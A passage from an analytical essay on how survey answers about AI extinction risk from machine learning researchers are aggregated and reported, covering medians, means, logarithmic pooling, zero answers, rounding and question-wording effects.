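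The reverse happened to the "on balance bad" box. According to AI Impacts, its median rose from 10% in 2022 to 15% in 2023, while its mean rose only from 17% to 18%. All ten medians that AI Impacts published for the five boxes in those two waves are multiples of five, as one would expect if people round their answers. Medians of rounded answers tend to stay the same and then jump. The shares of respondents who answered at least 5% and at least 10% change gradually, so they are a better guide to how answers changed between waves.

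### Replacing zeros with tiny fractions

In a footnote to the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace writes that it would not be surprising if many of the 0% and 1% answers meant tiny fractions of a percent. Grace adds that this is irrelevant to the median and "nearly irrelevant to the mean".

If the 25% of respondents who answered 0% in 2022 all meant 0.01%, the mean would rise by 0.0025 points. Treating the 1% answers as practically zero would change the mean by more, but still not by much. At least half of the respondents answered 5% or more, so at most a quarter can have answered 1%, and the mean would fall by at most a quarter of a point, from 14% to 13.75%. The median would stay at 5% in either case, because 0%, 0.01% and 1% are all below it.

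Other statistics are more sensitive to the exact size of the small answers. The lower quartile for the general extinction question was 1% in 2023, and it would fall to a tiny fraction of 1% if the 1% answers did. The geometric mean, which multiplies the answers together instead of adding them, also falls sharply when small answers become much smaller.

Grace's remark would not hold for the 5% answers. Changing the three 5s in the invented group to 0% lowers the median from 5% to 1.5% but the mean by only 0.75 points. The effect on the real 2023 answers would be similar. If everyone who answered 5% had meant a tiny chance, the mean would fall from 9% to about 8%. The median would drop below 5%, because only 38% of respondents would still be at or above 5%. The headline median therefore depends far more on whether people who write 5% mean 5% than on what people mean by 0%.

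### "At least 10%" or "greater than 10%"

The wording of the 10% threshold matters because answers cluster at exactly 10%. In the invented group, nine of the twenty people (45%) answer at least 10%, but only six (30%) answer more than 10%.

The paper on the 2023 survey uses both "at least" and "greater than", and the results for the loss-of-control question confirm that "at least" is right. Grace and colleagues give a median of exactly 10% for that question but write that 51.4% of respondents estimated a "greater than 10%" chance, a phrase that IFLScience repeated. If more than half of the answers had been above 10%, the median would have been above 10% too, so the 51.4% must include people who answered exactly 10%. Taken literally, "greater than" would overstate the number of highly worried researchers by including those people.

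The appendix to the journal version also contains a more serious inconsistency between medians and shares. In one table, Grace and colleagues report on respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Of these, 71% gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, and 41% gave an extremely good outcome more than 10%. The next table, for people who had thought more about the subject, gives medians of 5% for an extremely bad outcome and 15% for an extremely good one. These figures cannot all be correct if both tables describe the same people. With a median of 5%, at most half of the answers can be above 10%, and with a median of 15%, at least half must be 15% or more.

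Of the two tables, the table of shares is more likely to be wrong. It lists 1,113 people who had thought a lot about the subject and 621 who had thought little, and its percentages imply that about 1,000 people in these two groups put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. Only about 1,030 people in the whole survey put it at 10% or more. That would leave almost nobody at 10% or more among the roughly 970 other respondents, most of whom had presumably thought a moderate amount about the subject. Recalculating both tables from the public data would show which one is wrong.

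## Choosing one figure when some answers are zero

In the 2022 outcome question, the median answer was 5%, the mean was 14%, and 48% of respondents answered 10% or more. A journalist who wants one number could correctly report any of these. Combining the same 559 answers with the logarithmic pool, another standard formula, gives exactly 0%. These four figures measure different things, and the zero answers affect some of them far more than others.

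### What each figure describes

The main advantage of the median is that analysts don't have to decide how seriously to take extreme answers. A respondent who types 100% in protest, or 0% to mean "very small", counts only as one person above or below the middle. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, chose the median when reanalysing the ESPAI's timing questions, but had "very low" confidence that it improved on the mean.

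The median has two weaknesses. It doesn't reflect differences of opinion away from the middle, and it jumps when answers cluster. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 wave, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls both 5% and 10% misleading as medians for the extinction questions and puts the "real" one at about 8%. Rounding makes this plausible. If people whose opinion lies between 5% and 10% write whichever is nearer, those above 7.5% write 10%. Since 47% or 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, depending on the question, the middle respondent's opinion would be close to 7.5%. The argument doesn't apply to the outcome question, where only 38% answered 10% or more and the middle respondent is well inside the cluster at 5%.

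The mean is the right probability for someone who thinks that one of the respondents is correct but has no idea which one. This person should weight each answer by its chance of being correct, and because those chances are equal, the result is the mean. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) derive this condition for averaging, along with the conditions for other formulas, in *Every pooling rule has its world*. The mean is also convenient for decisions, because expected losses are proportional to probability. A 14% chance of a disaster means an expected loss of 14% of what would be lost if it happened.

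Grace and colleagues add that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when the individual guesses are poor. But that works best when people err in both directions, and near zero there is almost no room to err downward. Suppose everyone's considered opinion is 0.1%, but one person in ten carelessly writes 50%. The mean is then about 5.1%, fifty times too high, while the median is still 0.1%. Whether the mean or the median is better depends largely on whether the very high answers come from carelessness or insight, which we can't tell from the answers alone.

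A threshold share counts people instead of combining their answers, so it can reveal disagreement that the other two figures don't show. But it depends on the threshold the writer chooses. For the 2023 outcome question, "58% answered 5% or more" and "38% answered 10% or more" are both correct but leave quite different impressions. A reader also can't tell from the 38% figure whether everyone else answered 9% or 0%.

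Adamczewski was much more confident about another change, showing the range of the middle half of answers next to any single figure. For the general extinction question in 2023, the inferred quartiles would make this range "between 1% and 20%".

Grace and colleagues have used both means and medians for their best-known figures. Their much-quoted date of 2047 for a 50% chance of HLMI comes from taking the mean of respondents' probabilities for each year, while their best-known figure for extinction is a median. If they had also used the mean for the general extinction question, their headline figure for 2023 would have been 16.2%.

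### Linear and logarithmic pools

A pooling rule is a formula that combines several people's probabilities into one. The linear pool is a weighted mean:

linear pool = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ to pₙ are the answers and w₁ to wₙ are weights that add up to 1. If the weights are equal, this is the ordinary mean.

The logarithmic pool multiplies the answers instead of adding them. For a yes-or-no question and equal weights, it takes three steps:

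G = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

H = ((1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ))^(1/n)

logarithmic pool = G / (G + H)

G is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the event will happen, and H is the geometric mean of the probabilities that it won't. Dividing each by G + H makes the two pooled probabilities add up to 1. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), describes the logarithmic pool more simply as the geometric mean of the answers' odds, where the odds for an answer p are p / (1 − p).

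The linear and logarithmic pools give similar results for moderate answers. For 30% and 80%, Tammet and colleagues get 55% from the linear pool and 57% from the logarithmic one. The results differ more when an answer is close to zero. Adamczewski compares the pair 1% and 10% with the pair 0.1% and 10%. The mean barely changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of the odds drops from 3.2% to 1.0%.

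In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014), Dietrich and List argue that the choice depends on what the pooled figure is for and on what the people know. They defend the linear pool as a fair way to represent a group's opinions, but not as the best use of the group's evidence. When everyone has the same information but interprets it differently, they favour the logarithmic pool.

One reason to use the logarithmic pool is that it gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after their answers are combined. Suppose one person says 1% and another says 50%, and both then learn something that triples the odds. Their answers become 2.9% and 75%, with a mean of 39%. But the mean of their original answers is 25.5%, and tripling the odds of that gives 51%. The logarithmic pool gives 23% in either order.

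For people whose evidence doesn't overlap, Dietrich and List recommend a third rule, the multiplicative pool, which multiplies the odds without taking a root so that separate pieces of evidence reinforce each other. If two people both started at 50% and separately reached 10%, their pooled probability would be about 1.2%. With hundreds of respondents, most of them well below 50%, this rule would give a probability very close to zero even if nobody had answered 0%. But machine learning researchers read many of the same papers and arguments, so their evidence overlaps a lot.

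On this account, the logarithmic pool seems to fit the researchers' situation better, provided that their answers reflect evidence. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence who declined to take part in the survey, doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. If Dietterich is right, the survey is mainly an opinion poll. Fairness is then a better reason for choosing a pooling rule than the use of evidence, and fairness favours the mean.

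### One zero is enough

A single answer of 0% makes the product inside G zero, which makes the logarithmic pool zero too. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the "veto effect". About 140 people answered 0% to the outcome question in 2022. The pool would still be 0% if all but one of them had answered 50%.

An answer of 100% does the opposite, making H zero and the pool 100%. If a group includes answers of both 0% and 100%, the formula becomes 0 / 0 and has no value. Some software then returns 50%, but Tammet and colleagues note that this is a programmer's convention and doesn't follow from the rule. Dietrich and List avoid the problem by allowing only probabilities above zero into the formula.

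A single answer of zero forces a geometric mean to zero, whatever the other answers are. Partly for this reason, *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) combines experts' estimates with the linear pool, a weighted average of their probabilities. Adamczewski tried to use the geometric mean of the odds for the ESPAI's timing questions but couldn't, partly because many respondents had answered 0% or 100%. Zeros are even more common in those questions than in the outcome question. When the survey asked for the chance that machines could do every occupation within ten years, the median answer was 0% and the mean was 6%.

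### Cromwell's rule

Many statisticians would say that nobody should answer exactly 0% to the extinction questions. Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, suggests that zero probabilities are "in a sense, unreasonable". Lindley named this principle Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's appeal to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, a person should give a probability of 0 only to what logic shows to be false, and 1 only to what logic shows to be true.

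The argument comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Someone who starts at one in a million and sees evidence with a strength of a million ends up at about even odds, but someone who starts at zero stays there. John D. Cook's *musicians drunks and oliver cromwell* (2008) gives the example of a drunk who claims to predict coin flips. An observer who thinks this completely impossible will still think so after any number of correct predictions. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* makes the converse point that no finite amount of evidence could bring a person to exactly zero from any other starting point.

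Human extinction from AI is logically possible, so under Cromwell's rule 0% is the wrong probability for it, however small the risk. But the rule applies to beliefs, and a survey answer may be rounded. A researcher who puts the risk at one in ten million may write 0 because it is the nearest whole number. That answer doesn't break the rule, but an analyst would break it by entering the answer into the logarithmic pool as a literal zero.

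### Replacing the zeros with a small number

The obvious fix is to replace every 0% with a small probability e before pooling the answers. The table applies this to the twenty invented answers from the previous section, five of which are zeros.

| Zeros replaced with | Median | Mean | Geometric mean | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 14.70% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 14.48% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
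| 0.01% | 5% | 14.45% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 0.0001% | 5% | 14.45% | 0.54% | 0.67% |
| Not replaced | 5% | 14.45% | 0% | 0% |

The geometric mean in the fourth column is G. The logarithmic pool is slightly higher because of the division by G + H. As with the real answers, the median and the mean hardly react, but both of the other figures keep falling as e gets smaller. A formula shows how fast the geometric mean falls:

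geometric mean = e^z × (geometric mean of the non-zero answers)^(1 − z)

When the zero share z is 0.25, lowering e a thousandfold, from 0.1% to 0.0001%, divides the geometric mean by 1000^0.25, or about 5.6. The same factor applies to the 2022 outcome question, where 25% of answers were zero.

We can't tell from a typed 0 which row of the table is right. If it stands for any number that rounds down to zero, the respondent could have meant anything under 0.5%, and the logarithmic pool of the invented group could be anywhere between 0% and 5.4%, depending on which e the analyst picks.

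Adamczewski tried a version of this repair called winsorizing, which raises all answers below a lower limit to that limit and reduces those above a matching upper limit to that one. He decided against using it for a headline result because the choice of limits is "highly subjective" and changes the result so much. On the timing questions, the mean roughly matched the geometric mean of the odds with limits of about 10% and 90%. The two are also close for the invented group, where those limits give 16% and the mean is 14.45%. Using the mean therefore treats small answers much as if they had all been 10%, which Adamczewski considers extreme.

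### Trimmed means and evidence on accuracy

A trimmed mean leaves out the same number of answers at each end. Leaving out one at each end of the invented group lowers the mean from 14.45% to 11.1%. Leaving out two gives 9.3%, and leaving out five gives 6.9%. Trimming until only the two middle answers remain gives the median, 5%. Removing zeros raises the mean a little, but removing the high answers lowers it much more, so trimming both ends equally lowers the figure.

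The usual argument for trimming is that a few people are badly wrong. A commenter on the online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in a hundred million and one says one in ten. The mean is about one in a hundred, which would make the ticket look like a good buy. Another commenter agrees that trimming would help here, but gives an example with the same numbers in which ten people estimate their chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine of them reason from the length of the sequence that this is extremely unlikely. The tenth has looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19, so trimming would discard the only informed answer.

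Those who recommend the geometric mean of the odds argue that extreme answers often carry the most information. Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), interpret the logarithmic pool as an average of the experts' evidence. A person who answers 0.1% instead of 1% is claiming evidence about ten times as strong, but the difference barely changes the arithmetic mean.

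*Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that the geometric mean of the odds gives unreliable people too much power, because one absurdly small answer can pull it down without limit, whereas no single answer can move the mean of a large group very far. The essay also gives an example in which the odds method produces inconsistent results. Exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Pooling the odds separately for each event gives each one 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, while the means add up to 100%. A commenter replies that one can rescale the results, but then the figure for one event depends on whether anyone asked about the others. The same problem arises with the five boxes of the outcome question.

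Methods based on odds have done well in tests of accuracy. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) presents one developed from the forecasts of more than 1,300 experts. The method averages the logarithms of the odds and then moves the result further from 50%. Tammet and colleagues report that this kind of adjustment improved scores in forecasting tournaments. Commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* say that both the median and the average of log odds have beaten the mean on yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus.

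This evidence is a poor guide to the ESPAI. Tournament questions are resolved within a reasonable time, and forecasters know that someone will score their answers. Nobody can score forecasts of human extinction in the same way. Metaculus also doesn't accept a forecast of exactly 0%, so its results can't show how to handle the quarter of ESPAI respondents who gave that answer. The tests offer some support for using the median rather than the mean when answers include zeros, as the ESPAI's do, but they don't support any particular value of e.

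### How the figures reached the public

According to Scientific American, headlines about the 2023 survey were all variations on "researchers think there's a 5 percent chance" of AI wiping out humanity. This presents the median, the middle respondent's answer, as a forecast by the whole field. IFLScience did the same in its subheading, "Overall, they put the odds at around five percent", and mistook the median for a mean in the text of its article. The mean would be at least as good a candidate for a single collective forecast, and for the general extinction question it was three times the median.

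Scientific American reported the result more accurately, writing that half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, which doesn't suggest that the researchers agree. The text of the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) also accurately attributes that view to a majority of respondents. The headline omits the majority, so the view seems to be that of researchers in general, but 42% of respondents to the outcome question in 2023 answered below 5%.

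The Washington Examiner also repeats Grace's comment to New Scientist that the "general belief in a non-minuscule risk" is more telling than the exact percentage. If so, a share of respondents would make a better headline than 5%, since it measures how general the belief is. But readers could mistake a share such as 38% for a 38% chance of extinction, which is the reverse of the mistake that AI Impacts warned against. None of the three articles makes either mistake.

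All three leave out the respondents who answered 0%. The journalists could hardly have included them, because Grace and colleagues didn't report how many respondents gave that answer in 2023. In their abstract, they report that 38% to 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, depending on which of the four questions is used, but they give no comparable figure for the lowest answers.

Mowshowitz, a commentator who takes the risk seriously, recommends reporting medians of 5% to 10% and means of 9% to 19%, depending on the question. These ranges match the published results and show that the wording matters. He considers "a one in ten chance of doom" a little loose but acceptable. One in ten is a rough compromise between the medians and the means, which measure different things.

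Neither version includes the lowest answers, although a summary of the 2022 outcome question would need only one more clause to report that a quarter of respondents answered 0%.

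## What an answer of zero can mean: evidence on question wording

Someone who types 0% may believe that AI could never cause human extinction, or may hold a weaker opinion. The table lists five possible meanings of a 0% answer and the evidence that would support each.

| What the respondent may mean | Evidence for this reading |
|---|---|
| Extinction from AI is impossible | Still answers 0% on a scale with room for one in a billion |
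| The chance is too small to state in whole percents | Gives a tiny fraction on that scale |
| Nobody will ever build HLMI | Gives HLMI little chance in the timing questions, and answers above 0% when told to assume that it exists |
| AI could do serious harm, but nothing as bad as extinction | Writes 0% in the last box of the outcome question and a substantial number under "on balance bad" |
| The question is silly | Skips related questions, complains in the comments or answers carelessly throughout |

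Disbelief in HLMI probably explains few of the zeros. In 2022 a quarter of respondents wrote 0% in the last box of the outcome question, which assumes that HLMI exists. The general extinction question does not assume this, so people who doubt that HLMI is possible should have added to the zeros there, but at most a quarter of its answers were below 1% in either wave.

It is harder to rule out that some people answered zero in protest. AI Impacts reports that on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question in 2023 answered it. The most-skipped question, which 90% answered, was about when machines could do the job of an AI researcher. If the extinction questions had annoyed many people, more of them would probably have left the answer blank. But typing a 0 is hardly more work than skipping, so annoyed people may have done that instead.

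Some respondents may have answered zero because they misunderstood the question. Grace and colleagues suspected this in another part of the 2023 survey, where they asked how much AI progress the world would have lost over the past decade with half as much funding, or half as much of some other input. Far more people than they expected answered 0% or 100%. The extinction questions are less convoluted, though, and the team tested its questions on volunteers who thought aloud as they answered.

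Anyone could use the public 2023 data to test several of these readings, because at least 2,563 of the 2,778 respondents must have answered both the outcome question and one of the extinction questions. That minimum follows from the 2,704 answers to the first and 2,637 to the others. Someone who wrote 0% in the last box of the outcome question but 2% for the general extinction question didn't think extinction was impossible, while someone who wrote 0% both times may have thought it was impossible or may have rounded down twice.

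Telling "impossible" from "one in a million" requires a different kind of question. ESPAI respondents can type decimals, but the survey gives them no examples of very small probabilities to compare with. An experiment on members of the public provided such examples.

### The "1 in X" experiment

The experiment comes from *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), a report by Ezra Karger and colleagues. The report is mainly about a 2022 tournament in which experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting predicted global risks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The team also surveyed 912 college graduates for comparison. Karger describes the survey in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

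The team first asked the graduates for percentages, and their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was between the medians of the tournament's two groups. It then showed the same people a list of ten events with their probabilities, such as a coin toss landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (about 1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (about 1 in 10 million). This time, it asked them to answer by filling in the X in "1 in X".

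| Event by 2100 | Median percentage | Median "1 in X" answer | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction from AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

Both falls are close to six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million.

Since the team introduced the examples and the new format together, the experiment can't show which had more effect. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement attributed the effect to the format, arguing that "0.1%" sounds low and "1 in a thousand" sounds high. Another expected the examples to matter more and proposed testing this by showing one group rare events described in percentages and another group fairly common events described as "1 in X".

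Other research suggests that both matter. Pighin et al. (2023) describe evidence that a chance seems higher in the form "1 in X" than as a percentage. In one of the studies they cite, more people wanted a lottery ticket when its chance of winning was written as "1 in 27" than as "3.7%". Savadori and Pighin (2025), in *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication*, found that people could picture the "1 in X" form more easily. If that form also sounds more alarming, a person who isn't alarmed will choose a larger X. But these studies measured preferences and ratings on short scales, and they don't suggest an effect as large as 600,000-fold.

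In separate experiments on everyday hazards, people gave very different estimates depending on whether they filled in "1 in x" or "x in 100,000". Showing them comparison risks made them less likely to grossly overestimate rare events but did not remove the difference.

The "1 in X" format also has faults. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies over percentages for chances below 1%, but it also warns that readers may take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. Anyone who made this mistake in Karger's survey would have lowered their estimate while trying to raise it. People who think extinction is impossible also cannot answer at all, because no value of X stands for zero. Some forecasters in the tournament answered exactly 0, even though they could enter tiny decimals.

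Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about another round, in which the team removed the lowest probabilities from the list. Several respondents then chose the lowest number that remained. Karger thought they might be badly miscalibrated, or might just be saying that the risk was very low. If they only meant "as unlikely as anything on your list", then 1 in 30 million reflects the list as much as their opinion of AI. The original medians do fall just beyond the newborn's chance of becoming president.

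The medians may also make the change look more uniform than it was. Suppose that, of a hundred people, 49 first answer 0% or 1%, two answer 2%, and 49 answer 5% or more. The median is 2%. In the second round, the 51 people with the lowest answers switch to 1 in 30 million, and the other 49 keep their original answers. The median falls 600,000-fold, although nearly everyone who changed their answer started at 0% or 1%. The real change was probably spread more evenly across the group, but the medians alone can't rule out a pattern like this one.

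### Grace's replies

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace considers whether ESPAI respondents who write 5% might also mean something minuscule. One reply is that a person whose real estimate is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0 or 1 rather than 5.

Rounding may not be the problem, although the argument about it is good and fits the imagined hundred people. Karger suspects that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. Such a person has no exact estimate to round and chooses a number that sounds small, which may be 5 on a scale from 0 to 100.

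The ESPAI's median would fall sharply even if this explanation applied to only some of the 5% answers. In the 2023 outcome question, 42% of respondents answered below 5%, and about 20% answered at least 5% but less than 10%. If everyone in the first group meant about one in a million, the median would fall to that level if just over 8% of all respondents, all from the second group, meant the same. The mean would fall from 9% by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

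Grace's second reply is that people who give high answers can't really mean tiny ones. If 5% means less than 1%, it is unclear what 10% and 50% would mean. It would also be strange if many people really believed the risk was above 10% but hardly anyone believed it was near 5%. This reply is strong for answers of 50% or 90% but weaker for 10%, which some people may consider a low number when asked about something they don't expect to happen.

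In an example Karger gives, a New York Times journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan wanted to lean towards optimism. Asked whether that meant zero, she said no, "maybe like 15%".

Two surveys of the American public by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, provide similar evidence. The first offered a choice of phrases, and 66% of respondents called extinction from AI within ten years "not at all likely", while 46% said the same for the next fifty years. The second, *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, asked for a percentage chance by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was 15%. If the longer period made no difference, and the 46% in the first survey corresponded to the lowest 46% of answers in the second, "not at all likely" would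 cover answers from 0% to nearly 15%. The longer period must have made some difference, so this range is too wide, but the phrase probably covers more than zero and near-zero answers.

The third reply is that, as far as Grace knew, the effect had appeared only once, in an extreme and surprising result. This is less persuasive after Karger's further round, because people again moved towards the bottom of the list they saw. However, that round came from the same team and the same public survey, so it isn't an independent replication. When Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris in September 2024, the team had not yet tried the method on experts or superforecasters. No replication with machine learning researchers appears to have come out since.

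Grace and colleagues suggest that researchers may be less susceptible to wording than the public because of their expertise and quantitative training. But the ESPAI's timing questions show that wording still affects researchers' answers. The 2023 forecast for an even chance of HLMI was 2047 when the survey asked about tasks, and 2116 when it asked about the automation of all occupations. The task-based date also depended on the response format: respondents who filled in years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who filled in probabilities put it 34 years away. A twofold difference is large for a forecast used in planning, but far smaller than a factor of 600,000.

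Grace also argues that if thinking about rare events radically lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about advanced AI should give lower answers than others. Their answers are similar or somewhat higher. This would be better evidence if researchers had been randomly assigned to think about AI, because people who are worried about it have more reason to think about it. People can also think about AI for years without comparing its risks with those of rare events such as lightning strikes.

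Even if the effect is real, the lower answers may not be more accurate. In a small demonstration, Karger asked Rodriguez to guess the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed below 1 in a million, then changed this to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. Karger put the true value at about 1 in 50,000. So an example can raise an estimate as well as lower it, and can make it more accurate. A larger experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, a collaborator of Karger's, tests whether this works in general, using rare events with known frequencies. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers, but nobody can check answers about extinction in the same way.

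### Rounding, "don't know" and the range below 1%

Economists studied rounded probabilities before the ESPAI. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari examined the Health and Retirement Study, which asks older Americans for the percent chance of various events in their lives. The answers clustered at multiples of 5 and 10. Manski and Molinari judged how coarsely each person rounded from their answers to many questions, then replaced each answer with a range.

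An answer of 0 can therefore stand for different ranges, depending on how the respondent rounds. If a respondent only writes 0, 50 or 100, a 0 could mean anything up to 25%. If another writes 3% and 12% elsewhere, a 0 probably means less than 0.5%. ESPAI respondents also give several probabilities each, so an analyst could use their other answers to sort the people who answered 0%. Those who used decimals elsewhere would be the most likely to have meant exactly zero, or something extremely close to it.

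However, respondents rarely give decimals. Earlier research found that people tend to avoid percentages below 1 even when the instructions explicitly allow them. Some health-risk researchers use a scale with a drawing of a magnifying glass over the range from 0% to 1%, so that people have room to mark a small chance. This scale would suit the ESPAI because it separates zero from near-zero answers without suggesting what a typical rare event looks like.

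Some answers of 50% also mean something other than an even chance. In *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999), Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found that open questions produced more answers of 50 than questions that displayed a scale of probabilities. They concluded that many people use "fifty-fifty" to say that they have no idea. The ESPAI's extinction questions are open, so part of the upper tail of the answers, and therefore part of the mean, may come from respondents who had no idea.

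*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reviews evidence that people overestimate rare events and avoid answers close to 0 or 1. One cause is the "end-of-scale effect": when the true probability is close to zero, there is little room for errors below it. A researcher who thinks the risk is minuscule might therefore write 0% because of rounding, or 2% because of this tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. The share of zero answers could overstate how many researchers think extinction is impossible and understate how many think the risk is negligible.

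Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2016) found that people give more extreme probabilities for events that seem knowable in principle than for events that seem random. Extinction from AI could easily seem knowable, since a researcher may think that anyone who understood AI systems well enough could work out the answer. This view would encourage answers near 0% from some people and very high answers from others, which is roughly the pattern in the ESPAI. The survey has no question about which kind of uncertainty respondents see, so this explanation is untested.

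### Comparing the ESPAI's own questions

The ESPAI contains a few wording experiments of its own. In 2023 the mean for the outcome question was 9%, and the means for the three extinction questions ranged from 14.4% to 19.4%. One would expect the outcome question to have the highest mean, because "extremely bad" covers extinction and other disasters, and its instruction to assume HLMI rules out one way humanity could be safe.

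The assumption therefore makes the gap harder to explain. If someone gives HLMI an 80% chance of ever existing and writes 9% in the last box, HLMI contributes 0.8 × 9%, or 7.2%, to their answer to the general extinction question. To reach the mean of 16.2%, another 9 points would have to come from less advanced AI. Some researchers may well worry about viruses designed with the help of ordinary AI, but it is hard to believe that such dangers make up more than half of the average risk.

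The phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" might have raised the answers to the extinction questions. AI Impacts notes that it may make respondents think of different causes than the word "extinction" does. A respondent who can't imagine how AI would kill everybody may find it easy to imagine people losing all control over their future. That loss would also count as extremely bad in the outcome question, but respondents would include it only if they thought of it. The ESPAI has never asked about extinction alone, so we can't tell from its data how much the added words matter.

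Because the answers to the two kinds of question are close, Grace and colleagues instead suggest that most of the probability in the "extremely bad" box may be for extinction or disempowerment. The medians fit this idea, but the means make it doubtful. The broader category received the lower mean, so the answers must depend on something besides the events described.

The requirement that the five boxes add up to 100% is a more plausible explanation. Someone vaguely worried that AI could go badly can put that worry under "on balance bad", which had a mean of 18% in 2023. An extinction question has only one blank, so the same person may express the worry there. If 7 of those 18 points had gone into the last box instead, its mean would have been 16%, almost the same as for the general extinction question.

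The two formats can also draw different answers from people who have no idea. Such a person might write 50% in a single blank but 20% in each of five boxes, a difference of 30 points. About 24% of respondents would have to guess this way to produce the whole 7-point gap. Only about a quarter of the answers to the general extinction question were above 20%, so nearly all of those would have to be guesses, and ignorance can therefore account for only part of the gap.

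The formats were the same in 2022, when the gap was much smaller, which counts against any explanation based on format. The mean answer that year was 14% for the outcome question and 15.7% for the general extinction question. Sampling error is too small to have hidden a gap of 7 points. The change in question order in 2023 may have contributed to the larger gap that year. To separate the effects of order and format, a future wave could show each format to a random half of the respondents at the same point in the survey.

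The time limit made little difference. The mean was 14.4% for the 100-year question and 16.2% without a limit, a gap that chance could produce between groups of this size. The share who answered 10% or more fell from 47% to 41%, slightly more than chance would easily explain. Respondents may have paid little attention to the limit, or they may expect most of the danger within a century, as their forecasts for HLMI suggest.

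A deadline can matter much more for people who give near-zero answers. In a later project that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, 22 people with opposing views discussed the risk from AI at length. The sceptics put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1%. They put the chance of a broader set of disasters within the next thousand years at 30%. That set included extinction, and also the loss of at least half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. Because the second figure covers more outcomes, the longer period alone doesn't explain the rise. Still, someone who gives a near-zero answer to a question with a deadline may not believe that AI is safe.

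### Why a narrower question had higher answers

The loss-of-control question covers only one of the causes included in the general question, yet its median answer was twice as high in both waves. Grace suggested in 2022 that two similar groups happened to fall on either side of a dividing line, which explains much of this difference but not the difference in means. In 2023 the means were 19.4% for loss of control and 16.2% for the general question, and chance could easily account for only about 2.4 points of that 3.2-point difference. In 2022 the difference was 4.8 points in the same direction, but the groups were so small that this could have been chance.

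Naming a cause may have made the danger easier to imagine. Someone asked about "future AI advances" has to think of a way they could end in catastrophe, while the loss-of-control question supplies one. Some respondents may also have misread the loss-of-control question. If they took "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as a given, they would have estimated the chance of extinction once humans had already lost control, which can be much higher than the chance the survey was meant to measure.

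Neither explanation seems to apply to the lowest answers. The inferred upper quartile was 30% for the loss-of-control question and 20% for the general question, but the lower quartile was 1% for both. Describing a specific danger seems to have raised the answers of people who were already fairly worried but had little or no effect on the most sceptical quarter.

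## Who gives near-zero answers, and who did not respond

Some prominent researchers put the chance of extinction from AI close to zero. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, names Yann LeCun, who has publicly put it below 1%. ESPAI respondents are anonymous, and the published results don't give the share of zero or near-zero answers for any group. For 2023, they give each group's median and, by seniority, the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The rest answered below 5%, so the figures show roughly where low answers are more common, but not how many are zeros.

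### Seniority

Grace and colleagues measured seniority in three ways. The last column is simply the remainder.

| Group | 5% or more | Below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% | 42.2% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% | 37.7% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% | 41.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% | 43.7% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% | 41.2% |
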